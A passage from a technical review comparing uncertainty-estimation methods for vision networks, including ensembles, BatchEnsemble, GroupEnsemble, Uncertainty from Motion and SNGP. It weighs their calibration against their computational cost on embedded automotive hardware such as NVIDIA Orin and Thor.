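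Masksembles (Durasov et al., 2021) resembles MC dropout with a small set of fixed masks. Each member has its own mask, which always switches off the same units, and the designer chooses how far the masks overlap. The more they overlap, the more weights the members share and the less independent they are. Packed-Ensembles (Laurent et al., 2022) splits each layer's channels into groups that do not exchange information. Each group acts as a separate narrow network, but the hardware runs them all as one network.

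Halving the width of an ensemble member's convolutions halves their inputs and outputs, which cuts the arithmetic to a quarter. Four half-width members therefore need about as many multiplications as one full-width network. Havasi and colleagues included such a group in their comparison. The last three columns give the ECE on distorted photographs.

| Method | Time per CIFAR image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
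|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One network | 0.63 ms | 0.153 | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Separate heads only | 0.64 ms | 0.144 | 0.156 | 0.122 |
| MIMO | 0.64 ms | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.106 |
| TreeNet | 0.96 ms | 0.137 | 0.176 | 0.073 |
| BatchEnsemble of four | 2.55 ms | 0.129 | 0.191 | 0.110 |
| Four half-width networks | 0.82 ms | 0.089 | 0.111 | not tested |
| Four full networks | 2.54 ms | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.051 |

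MIMO improved calibration on both CIFAR datasets and added almost no time. On ImageNet the improvement disappeared. Havasi and colleagues explain that a ResNet-50 does not have enough capacity for even two independent subnetworks on ImageNet, so they gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5%, but calibration on distorted images did not improve. Engineers often trim networks to fit an embedded board, which probably leaves MIMO little spare capacity. The half-width networks look like the better option in this table, at 30% more time than one network, but without an ImageNet result we can't tell whether they would run short of capacity too.

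### How different are the members?

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured how much ensemble members disagree, since an ensemble's epistemic signal depends on that disagreement. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on heavily distorted copies. The average mutual information was 0.176 for four separate networks, 0.088 for four passes of MC dropout and 0.008 for four BatchEnsemble members. ECE rose as mutual information fell, from 0.206 for the separate networks to 0.251 for MC dropout and 0.308 for BatchEnsemble, compared with 0.323 for a single network. BatchEnsemble was no better than the single network at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.888 against 0.893.

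Gillis and Trappenberg argue that the members agree because every member's errors change the same shared weights, and these changes overwhelm the small adjustments specific to each member. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings open to separate networks. That limit alone doesn't force the members to agree, since even a small set of weight settings can produce very different functions.

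Wen and colleagues had found better results with wider networks trained for much longer. In their tests, BatchEnsemble was about as diverse as separate networks when training data were limited. Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that scale probably accounts for much of the difference. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. However, on extreme values held out from a housing dataset, epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.386 for separate networks but only to 0.073, about a fifth as much, for BatchEnsemble.

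In Havasi and colleagues' tests, MIMO's subnetworks disagreed as often as separately trained networks, which fits the idea that members need separate routes through the network. The network with separate heads cut the ECE on distorted CIFAR-100 images from 0.239 to 0.156 even though its heads made nearly identical predictions, so a low calibration error is not evidence of diversity.

### Five sets of queries in one detector

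*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to object detection, using a detection transformer, or DETR. The DETR's encoder turns the image into features. Its decoder starts from a list of learned vectors called object queries, and each query gathers information from the features to produce one box with a class and a confidence score. The queries also exchange information, which helps reduce duplicate detections.

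Group DETR, an existing training method, speeds up learning by training several groups of queries side by side, then discards all but one. GroupEnsemble keeps all five groups and uses a mask in the decoder to stop queries from exchanging information with other groups, so each group produces its own complete set of detections. In practice, the software processes the groups as a batch, which has the same effect and saves memory. With 300 queries per group, for example, one masked list of 1,500 would need 2.25 million pairwise comparisons, while five separate lists need 450,000 in total.

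The next step matches up the five sets. The algorithm goes through the detections from most to least confident. A detection joins an existing cluster if it has the same class and its box overlaps enough, with an intersection over union above 0.7, and otherwise it starts a new cluster. Each cluster becomes one final box $\bar b$ with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\bar b=\sum_i w_i b_i,\qquad \Sigma=\sum_i w_i(b_i-\bar b)(b_i-\bar b)^\top,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}$$

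Here $b_i$ is the four coordinates of a box and $c_i$ is its confidence. If five equally confident boxes have left edges at pixels 98, 100, 100, 100 and 102, the variance of that edge is 1.6. For a half-hidden pedestrian with left edges at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the variance is 50, a standard deviation of about seven pixels. An ordinary detector's confidence score does not give this information about position.

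The final confidence is the highest score in the cluster, multiplied by the share of groups that found the object. If three groups out of five detect a cyclist and the highest score is 0.9, the result is $0.6\times0.9=0.54$. Calibration depends heavily on this rule. Detection calibration error compares confidence with the share of detections that are correct. On Cityscapes street scenes, it was 10.4% with the rule, 13.4% with the unscaled maximum and 14.1% with the mean score. With either alternative, the five groups were worse calibrated than the plain detector, whose error was 11.8%.

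Yang and colleagues compared GroupEnsemble with an ensemble of five decoders and with MC dropout. For MC dropout, they copied one group of queries five times and applied different dropout to each copy. They also combined dropout with the five different groups. Probabilistic detection quality (PDQ) rewards boxes that are accurate and have suitable uncertainty, while mean average precision (mAP) measures detection accuracy alone. The fog is simulated, with a visibility of 150 metres. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs.

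| Dataset and method | Calibration error | PDQ | mAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Cityscapes** | | | |
| Plain detector | 11.8 | 9.4 | 37.8 |
| MC dropout | 10.9 | 18.9 | 38.5 |
| GroupEnsemble | 10.4 | 18.8 | 38.7 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 10.4 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| Ensemble | 9.8 | 19.3 | 38.8 |
| **Foggy Cityscapes** | | | |
| Plain detector | 17.1 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| MC dropout | 14.6 | 17.7 | 26.4 |
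| GroupEnsemble | 14.4 | 17.2 | 26.2 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 14.0 | 19.1 | 26.6 |
| Ensemble | 12.1 | 17.5 | 26.4 |
| **COCO** | | | |
| Plain detector | 11.1 | 9.7 | 43.1 |
| MC dropout | 10.4 | 17.4 | 43.2 |
| GroupEnsemble | 10.3 | 16.8 | 43.6 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 10.3 | 19.1 | 43.6 |
| Ensemble | 9.2 | 19.1 | 43.8 |

In fog, GroupEnsemble achieved just over half of the ensemble's improvement in calibration. Its error rose by 4.0 points from clear to foggy scenes, compared with 2.3 for the ensemble and 5.3 for the plain detector. The plain detector's low PDQ is expected, since it gives no estimate of spatial uncertainty.

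The decoder took 10.7 ms in the plain detector, 18.4 ms with GroupEnsemble and 53.4 ms in the ensemble. GroupEnsemble added 0.7% to the parameters, and the ensemble added 107%. MC dropout also took 18.4 ms and gave similar results, so the speed comes from running the groups in parallel rather than from learning different queries. Three groups give a calibration error of 10.6 on clear scenes in 15.4 ms, while nine give 10.3 in 26.6 ms.

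These times come from an A6000, a desktop workstation graphics card, and cover only the decoder. If the rest of the detector took 30 ms, the totals would be 40.7, 48.4 and 83.4 ms, so GroupEnsemble would add 19% to the total time, compared with 72% to the decoder time alone. Clustering would add some time. The ensemble ran its five decoders one after another to save memory, and might have been faster in parallel. On an embedded chip with less parallel capacity, the five query groups could slow the decoder more than they did here.

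The ensemble is also weaker than a full deep ensemble because its members share one frozen encoder. If fog removes a pedestrian from the encoder's features, all five decoders will probably miss the pedestrian, and so will all five query groups. A full ensemble would take longer to run, but its members might disagree more in fog, so GroupEnsemble could lose more reliability than the table shows.

### Comparing one frame with the next

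A vehicle's camera usually films the same wall or parked car many times. Uncertainty from Motion (UfM*) uses these repeated views to spread an ensemble's computation over time. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) applies the method to networks that estimate depth from a single camera. The network runs once per image, and the method compares its estimates with those from earlier views. With an ensemble, a different member can process each frame in turn. The method also works with a single network, whose estimates for the same surface may change as the camera moves.

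Each predicted depth map contains tens of thousands of points, so the algorithm summarises it as a small set of three-dimensional Gaussian blobs. A whole room needs only about 700. The algorithm projects the new blobs and the stored ones onto the current image, matches those that overlap, and measures how far apart each matched pair is in space. For two blobs of the same shape, this measure is the squared distance between their centres. If a chair appears at 2.0 metres in one frame and, after correcting for the camera's movement, at 2.4 metres in the next, the disagreement is 0.16 square metres. The algorithm keeps a running average of this value for each blob and converts the averages into an uncertainty for every pixel.

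Sudhakar and colleagues tested the method on 100 indoor video sequences from ScanNet, using networks trained on a different indoor dataset. One calibration error concerns the probability that the true depth is within 25% of the estimate, and the other concerns the predicted quantiles. The energy and memory figures cover only what uncertainty estimation adds to the depth network. They measured energy on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer.

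| Method | Calibration error, within 25% | Calibration error, quantiles | Energy per image | Memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1,857 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| BatchEnsemble of ten | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1,580 mJ | 2 MB |
| Aleatoric output only | 0.24 | 0.19 | 10 mJ | 0.01 MB |
| Uncertainty from Motion, alternating ensemble | 0.12 | 0.13 | 66 mJ | 1,245 MB |
| Uncertainty from Motion, one network with aleatoric output | 0.13 | 0.13 | 61 mJ | 0.04 MB |

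With one network, the method had 24% to 28% lower calibration error than the ensemble and used about 3% of the energy and 0.02% of the memory. The memory figure includes 0.2 MB for smoothing that is not in the table. Running all ten members on every frame and then comparing frames raised the energy back to 1,810 mJ without improving either calibration error, so the comparison across frames provides most of the benefit. This comparison took about 24 ms per image on two processor cores, while the full ensemble added 252 ms on the graphics processor.

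The method needs a static scene, known camera positions and overlapping views. Road scenes often contain moving objects, which Sudhakar and colleagues leave to future work. An oncoming car at 20 metres per second moves 67 centimetres between frames at 30 Hz, and the method would count that movement as disagreement. The camera positions can come from ordinary mapping software, and the method tolerated modest errors in them. The benefit shrank as the researchers skipped more frames and the views overlapped less.

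Comparing views also misses consistent mistakes. The indoor-trained networks were almost never accurate on outdoor scenes, including driving sequences from KITTI-360, yet the uncertainty from both the ensemble and the new method stayed far too low. If the estimates vary by one metre while the error is 50 metres, comparing views detects only the one-metre variation. There are no earlier views of a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, so the disagreement is zero and the vehicle has to rely on the uncertainty the network gives for that single frame.

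## What do the methods cost on embedded hardware?

Most of the running times so far come from desktop or data-centre graphics cards. A vehicle's computer is slower, has less power and cooling, and runs many other programs at the same time. A method that adds 20% to the running time on a data-centre card may add much more or much less in a car, depending on which operations the car's chip runs quickly.

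### The computer in a vehicle

NVIDIA's Orin and its successor, Thor, are two current automotive computers. Most of the figures below come from NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*. The power figures come from NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025) for Orin and from NVIDIA (2025) for Thor.

| | Orin | Thor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 254 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
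| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Camera image processing | 1.85 gigapixels/s | 3.5 gigapixels/s |
| Power, whole developer kit | 200 W | 350 W |

The chip itself uses only part of that power. *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022) gives 50 to 60 W for the automotive Orin with air cooling and 100 W with liquid cooling.

Peak computing speed rose fourfold from Orin to Thor, but memory bandwidth rose only 37%. Methods that read a lot of extra data per frame therefore gain less from the newer chip. For example, in variance propagation through a ViT-Base network, reading the 344 MB of weight variances takes at least 1.7 ms on Orin and 1.3 ms on Thor.

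The peak figures are also optimistic. For a related robotics module, NVIDIA lists 1,035 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, a technique that skips weights set to zero in a fixed pattern. Thor's 1,000 trillion is so close that it probably includes the gain from sparsity too, in which case an ordinary network would get at most half of it.

Mobileye, a rival supplier, builds much less powerful chips. According to its *Meet EyeQ®6* (2022), the EyeQ6 High has three times the computing power of its predecessor and uses 25% more electricity. The article gives no absolute figure for computing power, but 42how's *Is Mobileye really not doing well?* gives 34 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of Orin's. Mobileye argues that its specialised accelerators get good results despite modest peak figures. They work well for the operations they were built for, but these may not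 include an unusual output layer.

The frame rate depends on the cameras a manufacturer fits, up to a limit set by the image processor. A camera with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels produces about 0.25 gigapixels per second at 30 Hz, so Orin can process the output of seven such cameras and Thor fourteen. Eight lower-resolution cameras at 30 Hz produce 240 images per second, which leaves 4.2 ms per image if one network processes them in turn.

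That network usually shares the chip with other workloads. In a system for supervised driving, NVIDIA assigns active safety, automated driving and parking to one Orin. NVIDIA (2019) stated in slides that the most demanding driving conditions require 20 or more networks. The company now describes a shift towards one large model that takes in sensor data and outputs a path for the vehicle. Ensembles would be no easier to run with such a model, because five copies would multiply nearly the whole workload by five.

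### Does an ensemble really not fit?

Ensembles of small networks can run in real time, although papers on single-pass methods often say that ensembles are too slow. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, timed ensembles of DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. An ensemble of five took 2.5 ms per image and an ensemble of fifty took 17.7 ms, which is still fast enough for a 30 Hz camera. MC dropout with 32 passes took 13.6 ms.

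These timings were measured on a desktop computer's processor using all 16 threads, not on embedded hardware. But each model takes up only 4.7 MB, so a vehicle computer could easily store five.

The small ensemble was also useful. Grewal and colleagues tested a simulated car in rain, fog, snow and darkness, and with deliberately faulty networks. They checked whether disagreement among ensemble members about the steering angle could predict that the car would leave the road one to three seconds later. Ensembles of five and fifty members both caught 94% of the failures on average, but 78% of warnings were correct with five members and 96% with fifty. The extra 45 members therefore mostly reduced false alarms.

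DAVE-2 processes images of 80 by 160 pixels and outputs one number. A full Cityscapes image has 164 times as many pixels, and a segmentation network has to label all of them. On a workstation GPU, Mukhoti and colleagues measured 275 ms per image for a large segmentation network, 876 ms for an ensemble of three and 1,577 ms for five passes of MC dropout, although they had not optimised the ensemble or MC dropout for speed.

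Ensembles of faster segmentation networks come closer to finishing within the time between camera frames. PIDNet, a network designed for real-time use, takes 11.9 ms per image on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer one generation older than Orin. Running five ensemble members in sequence would take 59 ms, too long for a 30 Hz camera, which produces a frame every 33 ms. Ditty reports that Orin runs standard benchmarks up to five times as fast as Xavier. If PIDNet gained the full factor of five, the five members would take about 12 ms on Orin, well under the 33 ms limit.

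With eight cameras, one PIDNet would need 19 ms on Orin to process each round of images, and an ensemble of five would need 95 ms. If Thor delivered its full fourfold speedup, the ensemble would take 24 ms, leaving 9 ms for the vehicle's other computation. These are rough estimates based on peak gains, but they show that the usual claim is too broad. An ensemble can fit for one camera or a small network, but probably not for surround-view segmentation on a shared chip.

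Energy is a separate limit. Sudhakar and colleagues measured a ten-member depth ensemble on Orin and found that it added 1,857 mJ per image. At 30 images per second, that would add 56 W, about as much as the air-cooled automotive chip uses in total.

### A Gaussian last layer on a Jetson

Goan and Fookes (2023), in *Uncertainty in Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on Embedded Systems*, measured a single-pass method on the Xavier. They take a trained segmentation network and, in the last layer only, replace each weight with a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the trained value.

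The variances come from a short extra round of training. After a warm-up of 1,000 steps, training continues for another 4,000 at a constant learning rate, and the software saves the last layer's weights every 50 steps. A weight that varies a lot across the 80 snapshots gets a large variance. Goan and Fookes treat the weights as independent, so they can calculate each logit's variance with the usual last-layer formula. They then add a constant for noise. The chip can apply the formula to every pixel with one extra convolution.

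The remaining step turns uncertain logits into class probabilities without sampling. If logit $j$ has mean $m_j$ and variance $v_j$, the average of its exponential has an exact formula, and Goan and Fookes put that average into the softmax:

$$\hat p_j=\frac{e^{m_j+v_j/2}}{\sum_k e^{m_k+v_k/2}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one, but they can rise when uncertainty should lower them. Suppose the logit for "pedestrian" has mean 2 and variance 4, while the logit for "signpost" is exactly 0. The plain softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.88. Averaging the softmax over the uncertain logit lowers this to about 0.78, as it should, but the formula raises it to 0.98. If every class has the same variance, the variances cancel and the result is the plain softmax. A planner has to read the uncertainty from the separate variance output, because the class probability may not fall when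 uncertainty is high.

Goan and Fookes compiled the networks with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for optimising trained networks, and ran them in 16-bit half precision. The table shows their Cityscapes frame rates converted to milliseconds per frame.

| Network | Ordinary, frames per second | With uncertainty | Added time | Change in mIoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPLiteSegT | 72.5 | 65.9 | 1.4 ms | −0.8 points |
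| PPLiteSegB | 56.9 | 52.0 | 1.7 ms | −0.9 points |
| PIDNet | 84.3 | 69.4 | 2.6 ms | −0.3 points |
| BiSeNetV1 | 68.8 | 57.4 | 2.9 ms | −0.2 points |
| ENet | 45.2 | 30.7 | 10.4 ms | none |

Four of the five networks slowed by less than 3 ms per image and stayed far above 30 frames per second. ENet took 10.4 ms longer and barely kept up with a 30 Hz camera. The same kind of output layer can take seven times as long in one network as in another. One possible reason is the last layer's resolution, since the extra computation happens at every location.

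The added time also varied between datasets. For BiSeNetV1 it was 2.4 ms on ADE20K (indoor and outdoor scenes) and 9.3 ms on COCO-Stuff (everyday photographs). Both datasets have well over a hundred classes, so the number of classes alone can't explain the difference. An engineer would have to time the exact network that will go into the vehicle.

Goan and Fookes's experiment shows that a Gaussian last layer is practical to run on an old embedded computer, but the quality of its uncertainty estimates is much less clear. They judged it only by looking at example images. Epistemic uncertainty was highest inside objects and aleatoric uncertainty along their edges, which is plausible, but they report no calibration error, error ranking or test on unfamiliar scenes.

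### Smaller boards and microcontrollers

Propagating variances through the whole network can also add little running time and memory on a small board. Qendro, Ramos and colleagues did this in *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) for networks trained with dropout, on two NVIDIA boards, the Jetson TX2 and the less powerful Jetson Nano. Their method added at most 20% to running time and 5% to memory. Ensembles of three to ten networks took two to eight times as long as their method, and MC dropout took up to 28 times as long.

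Qendro and colleagues' method increased running time by only 20%, while Calibrated Variance Propagation nearly tripled the running time of a vision transformer. But Qendro and colleagues used five-layer networks that recognise human movements and spoken words. Each of their convolutional layers performs one convolution for the mean and another for the variance, which doubles the main arithmetic. Since the total time rose by only 20%, most of it was probably fixed overhead, such as starting each operation. Arithmetic takes up more of the time in a large camera network, so the method should come closer to doubling the running time there.

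The uncertainty estimates were good on these tasks. The method had a better log score than an ensemble of ten on all three datasets, though MC dropout with 30 passes narrowly beat it on one. Memory can also become the limit before speed does. On the Nano, five ensemble members filled the 4 GB of memory, and the board began moving data to and from much slower storage.

Microcontrollers have less than a thousandth of that memory. In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) designed a method for chips with tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory. They attach small predictors at two points in the network. Each predicts a layer's activations from the previous layer's and estimates how much each activation normally varies. The uncertainty score measures how far the actual activations fall from the prediction, in units of that variation. A corrupted image may produce an unusual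 transition between layers even when the final softmax confidence is high.

The predictors increase the number of multiplications by less than 2% and add a few tens of kilobytes of storage. On CIFAR-10 and its distorted copies, the predictors' AUROC for ranking errors was 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the softmax baseline and 0.86 for an ensemble. For detecting house numbers, their AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the baseline and 0.92 for the ensemble.

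The timings need more caution. On the larger of two microcontrollers, the CIFAR-10 network took 95 ms with the softmax baseline and 83 ms with SNAP-UQ, although SNAP-UQ requires more computation. Lamaakal and colleagues note that their SNAP-UQ version fuses operations when compiled and omits the baseline's entropy calculation, so the comparison reflects differences in implementation as well as method. Their ensemble took 125 ms, only 1.3 times as long as one network, which is hard to reconcile with running several full-sized members in turn. The memory limits are more convincing. No CIFAR-10 ensemble fitted on the smaller chip.

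### One variance for every pixel

Distance-aware output layers add computation that isn't apparent from image classification tests. SNGP computes variance as $\phi^\top\hat\Sigma\phi$, where $\phi$ is the vector of $D$ random features and $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying $\hat\Sigma$ by $\phi$ takes $D^2$ multiplications and the final product takes another $D$, for a total of about 1.05 million with 1,024 features.

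A classifier does this once per image, which hardly matters. A segmentation network does it at every location in its output map. For a map of 256 by 128 locations,

$$32{,}768\times(1{,}024^2+1{,}024)\approx 3.4\times10^{10}$$

or 34 billion multiplications. Each comes with an addition, so the chip performs about 69 billion operations. At the peak half-precision rates that Ditty gives for Orin, this takes 6.5 ms on the general-purpose units and 0.8 ms on the units built for matrix multiplication. The original version of SNGP has a separate matrix for each class. With 19 classes the times become 123 ms and 15 ms, and real software seldom reaches peak speed. On a chip with 34 trillion operations per second, the variances alone would take 38 ms.

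DDU needs a similar amount of computation because it also uses one covariance matrix per class. With 256 features and 19 classes, computing its densities takes about 41 billion multiplications for the same map.

Several shortcuts reduce the work for SNGP:

| Calculation | Multiplications per location | Whole map |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full matrix for each of 19 classes | 19.9 million | 653 billion |
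| One full matrix for all classes | 1.05 million | 34 billion |
| One matrix, 64 main directions | 67,000 | 2.2 billion |
| One matrix, diagonal only | 2,000 | 67 million |

The diagonal version needs the least memory and compute, but it can lose the information about how far an input is from the training data. Suppose a model has two random features, and 400 training examples all have $\phi=(1,1)$ and add a precision of 0.25 each. The full matrix gives a familiar input at $(1,1)$ a variance of 0.01 and an unfamiliar one at $(1,-1)$ a variance of 2. The diagonal version gives both a variance of 0.02 because it tracks how well the training data covered each feature separately, not which combinations of features occurred. Random cosine features are especially prone to this problem because each has roughly the same typical size everywhere, and only their combination shows where an input lies.

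A low-rank version is safer because it can overestimate the variance but never underestimate it. It keeps the directions that the training data determined best and treats all others as if there had been no data. Whether 64 directions are enough depends on the features, and an engineer can check by comparing the result with that of the full matrix on stored images. Computing the variance at half the resolution in height and width also cuts the work to a quarter, but may miss small objects.

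### Fewer bits and missing operations

Embedded chips run fastest with low-precision numbers, but uncertainty calculations are unusually sensitive to low precision. Half precision can only store numbers up to 65,504. The exponential of a logit exceeds this once the logit passes about 11.1, and the variance of the exponential overflows at smaller logits. For example, a logit with mean 5 and variance 1 has an exponential whose variance is about 103,000.

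Goan and Fookes met this problem in their last step. The standard formula for the variance of a ratio was prone to overflow in half precision, so they used a simpler one that leaves out two divisions but isn't equivalent. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged and should leave the uncertainty unchanged too, but in their formula, adding 2.3 to every logit makes the stated spread about ten times as large. Either subtracting the largest logit first, as ordinary softmax software does, or running this small step in 32 bits would avoid most overflows.

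Small variances can also disappear in propagation methods that store mean squares instead of variances. If an activation has a mean of 30 and a variance of 0.05, recovering the variance means subtracting 900 from 900.05. Half-precision numbers near 900 are 0.5 apart, so 900.05 rounds to 900 and the variance becomes zero.

Eight-bit numbers allow only 256 levels. If these are spread evenly from 0 to 1, variances of 0.0005 and 0.0015 both round to zero, though one is three times the other. SNAP-UQ stores the logarithm of the variance instead, so each level differs from the next by a fixed percentage. It then looks up the required scale in a 256-entry table, which avoids computing exponentials on the chip.

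Full covariance matrices are harder to store in fewer bits. In the example with 400 training examples, the variance at $(1,1)$ is small because large positive and negative entries almost cancel. Rounding the matrix to 8 bits changes that variance from 0.0099 to 0.0079. With ten times as many training examples, the same rounding makes the variance exactly zero.

Quantisation could also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Engineers usually choose the range of an 8-bit activation by running familiar images through the network, and the chip clips anything outside that range. An unusual object may produce an activation far above the range, which clipping reduces to the largest familiar value. A method that measures distance between features then loses part of its signal. An accuracy test on ordinary images would not reveal this, so it makes sense to repeat the uncertainty tests on the finished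 8-bit network.

Some operations don't run on the target chip. TensorRT did not support the unpooling layers in ENet, so Goan and Fookes replaced them with interpolation and briefly retrained the network. They also found that ENet and BiSeNetV2 ran slower on the Jetson than their speeds on desktop GPUs had suggested. They attribute this to interpolation in ENet and depth-wise convolutions in BiSeNetV2, which TensorRT had not optimised as well as other operations.

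Newer hardware changes which operations are a problem. Orin has a separate accelerator for 8-bit networks, which supplies 87 of the chip's 254 trillion operations per second. Ditty lists softmax and a dedicated unit for depth-wise convolutions among the accelerator's additions since the Xavier version. If the accelerator can't run a cosine or a covariance product, the graphics processor has to do it, and the features must pass through memory first. NVIDIA's specification for Thor lists no such accelerator, so a division of work tuned for Orin may not carry over to Thor.

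### Average time and worst-case time

All these studies report average times. Goan and Fookes, for example, averaged over 1,000 passes. For a vehicle, the slowest frames also matter. Suppose BiSeNetV1 with uncertainty takes 17.4 ms on 99 frames out of 100, and 40 ms on the other because another program is using the graphics processor. The average is 17.6 ms, well within the 33.3 ms available per frame at 30 Hz, but the system still misses a deadline every 3.3 seconds on average.

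NVIDIA supplies a scheduler for Orin that plans the order of tasks in advance and does not interrupt a task once it has started. This makes timing more predictable, but the schedule has to reserve each task's longest running time. If one pass averages 12 ms and can take 16 ms, five passes in sequence need 80 ms in the schedule rather than 60 ms. A long variance calculation can also delay an urgent task, unless the engineer splits the calculation into shorter pieces.

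A Gaussian last layer or a distilled student does the same arithmetic on every frame, so its running time should vary little on an otherwise idle chip. The running time of methods that match objects varies more with the scene. GroupEnsemble clusters more boxes on a crowded street than on an empty road, and Uncertainty from Motion compares more surfaces in a cluttered scene. An average over mixed footage would understate how long these methods take in busy traffic, where a late result is most dangerous.

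Other programs can interfere with any method. Lamaakal and colleagues switched off interrupts while timing their microcontrollers, which gives clean comparisons but removes one of the delays a working device would have. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor computers for robots let engineers divide the graphics processor into isolated parts, so that a time-critical network keeps its own share. The network is then limited to that share at all times, and the engineer has to measure the uncertainty method again on the smaller processor.

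## How much reliability is lost when conditions change?

A vehicle depends most on its uncertainty estimates when rain, darkness or an unfamiliar place makes its network less accurate. Distilled students lose some reliability because their uncertainty rises less in fog than their teacher's. For SNGP, DDU and the other methods that measure distance or density, the loss depends heavily on which is tested: calibration, error ranking or out-of-distribution detection.

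### A comparison on four datasets

In 2022, Postels and colleagues compared these methods with MC dropout, deep ensembles and the softmax baseline. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. These datasets add 15 kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, to the test photographs at five strengths each. For segmentation, they used Cityscapes-C, which applies the same distortions to street scenes, and CARLA-C, a dataset they made with the CARLA driving simulator.

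The CARLA-C networks were trained on midday scenes in four simulated towns. The tests lower the sun in steps from directly overhead to five degrees below the horizon, or increase the rain in four steps. The routes and objects are the same in every test condition, so CARLA-C measures the effect of light and weather but not of moving to a new city.

Postels and colleagues say they measure calibration, but what they measure is error ranking. They chose it because most of these methods, SNGP excepted, output an uncertainty score that is not a probability. One of their two metrics is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. The other, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), sorts all $N$ predictions from most to least certain and compares the accuracy $F_i$ of the first $i$ with the accuracy $F$ of the whole set:

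$$\mathrm{AULC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F_i}{F}-1,\qquad \mathrm{rAULC}=\frac{\mathrm{AULC}}{\mathrm{AULC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

The rAULC is about 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a network makes four predictions and gets three right. If the mistake is ranked last, the AULC is 0.25, the best possible. If it is ranked third, the AULC is 0.14, so the rAULC is 0.14/0.25 = 0.56, while the AUROC is 0.67.

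The comparison also includes three methods that estimate the density of a network's features. MIR adds reconstruction training, DCU adds contrastive training, and PostNet converts learned densities into a Dirichlet distribution. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the rAULC. The results are averages over five training runs, although an appendix lists three runs for segmentation.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
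|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax baseline | 0.782 / 0.708 | 0.762 / 0.596 | 0.815 / 0.737 | 0.854 / 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 / 0.829 | 0.818 / 0.726 | 0.846 / 0.785 | 0.843 / 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 / 0.833 | 0.824 / 0.713 | 0.835 / 0.751 | 0.863 / 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 / 0.766 | 0.788 / 0.623 | 0.833 / 0.759 | 0.853 / 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.673 / 0.441 | 0.635 / 0.339 | 0.731 / 0.542 | 0.467 / −0.038 |
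| MIR | 0.790 / 0.697 | 0.726 / 0.514 | 0.729 / 0.564 | 0.744 / 0.619 |
| DUQ | 0.773 / 0.614 | did not train | did not train | did not train |
| DCU | 0.794 / 0.706 | 0.750 / 0.558 | not tested | not tested |
| PostNet | 0.784 / 0.676 | 0.743 / 0.603 | not tested | not tested |

### How much of the ensemble's advantage does SNGP keep?

On CIFAR-10-C, the ensemble raises the AUROC from the softmax baseline's 0.782 to 0.850, a gain of 0.068. SNGP gains 0.051, or 75% as much. It achieves 42% of the ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100-C, 90% on Cityscapes-C and none on CARLA-C. SNGP is much faster than repeated sampling. On a V100 data-centre graphics card, it took 0.44 ms per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.36 ms for the ordinary network and 5.17 ms for ten passes of MC dropout.

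These percentages are sensitive to small changes in AUROC and to the choice of metric. The ensemble gains only 0.020 AUROC on Cityscapes-C, so if it had scored 0.840 instead of 0.835, SNGP's share of the gain would have been 72%. By rAULC, SNGP keeps 46% of the gain on CIFAR-10-C and 23% on CIFAR-100-C, but it scores higher than the ensemble on Cityscapes-C.

The CARLA-C results contradict the paper's claim that SNGP consistently outperforms the softmax. SNGP scores slightly below the softmax on both metrics. A difference of 0.001 in AUROC doesn't show that SNGP is worse, but there is no sign of an improvement. MC dropout also scores below the softmax, which has the highest rAULC of all the methods. In the test most like driving, the softmax therefore ranked errors about as well as any other method, without extra computation.

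An average over all conditions can hide what happens in the worst one. In one example from Postels and colleagues, with the sun five degrees below the horizon, every network labeled the whole sky as a building. The softmax network was the most confident in this mistake and was uncertain only near the edges of objects, while SNGP, MIR and MC dropout gave the wrong areas higher uncertainty. This is only one scene, but large, confident mistakes like this are the most important ones for a vehicle to detect.

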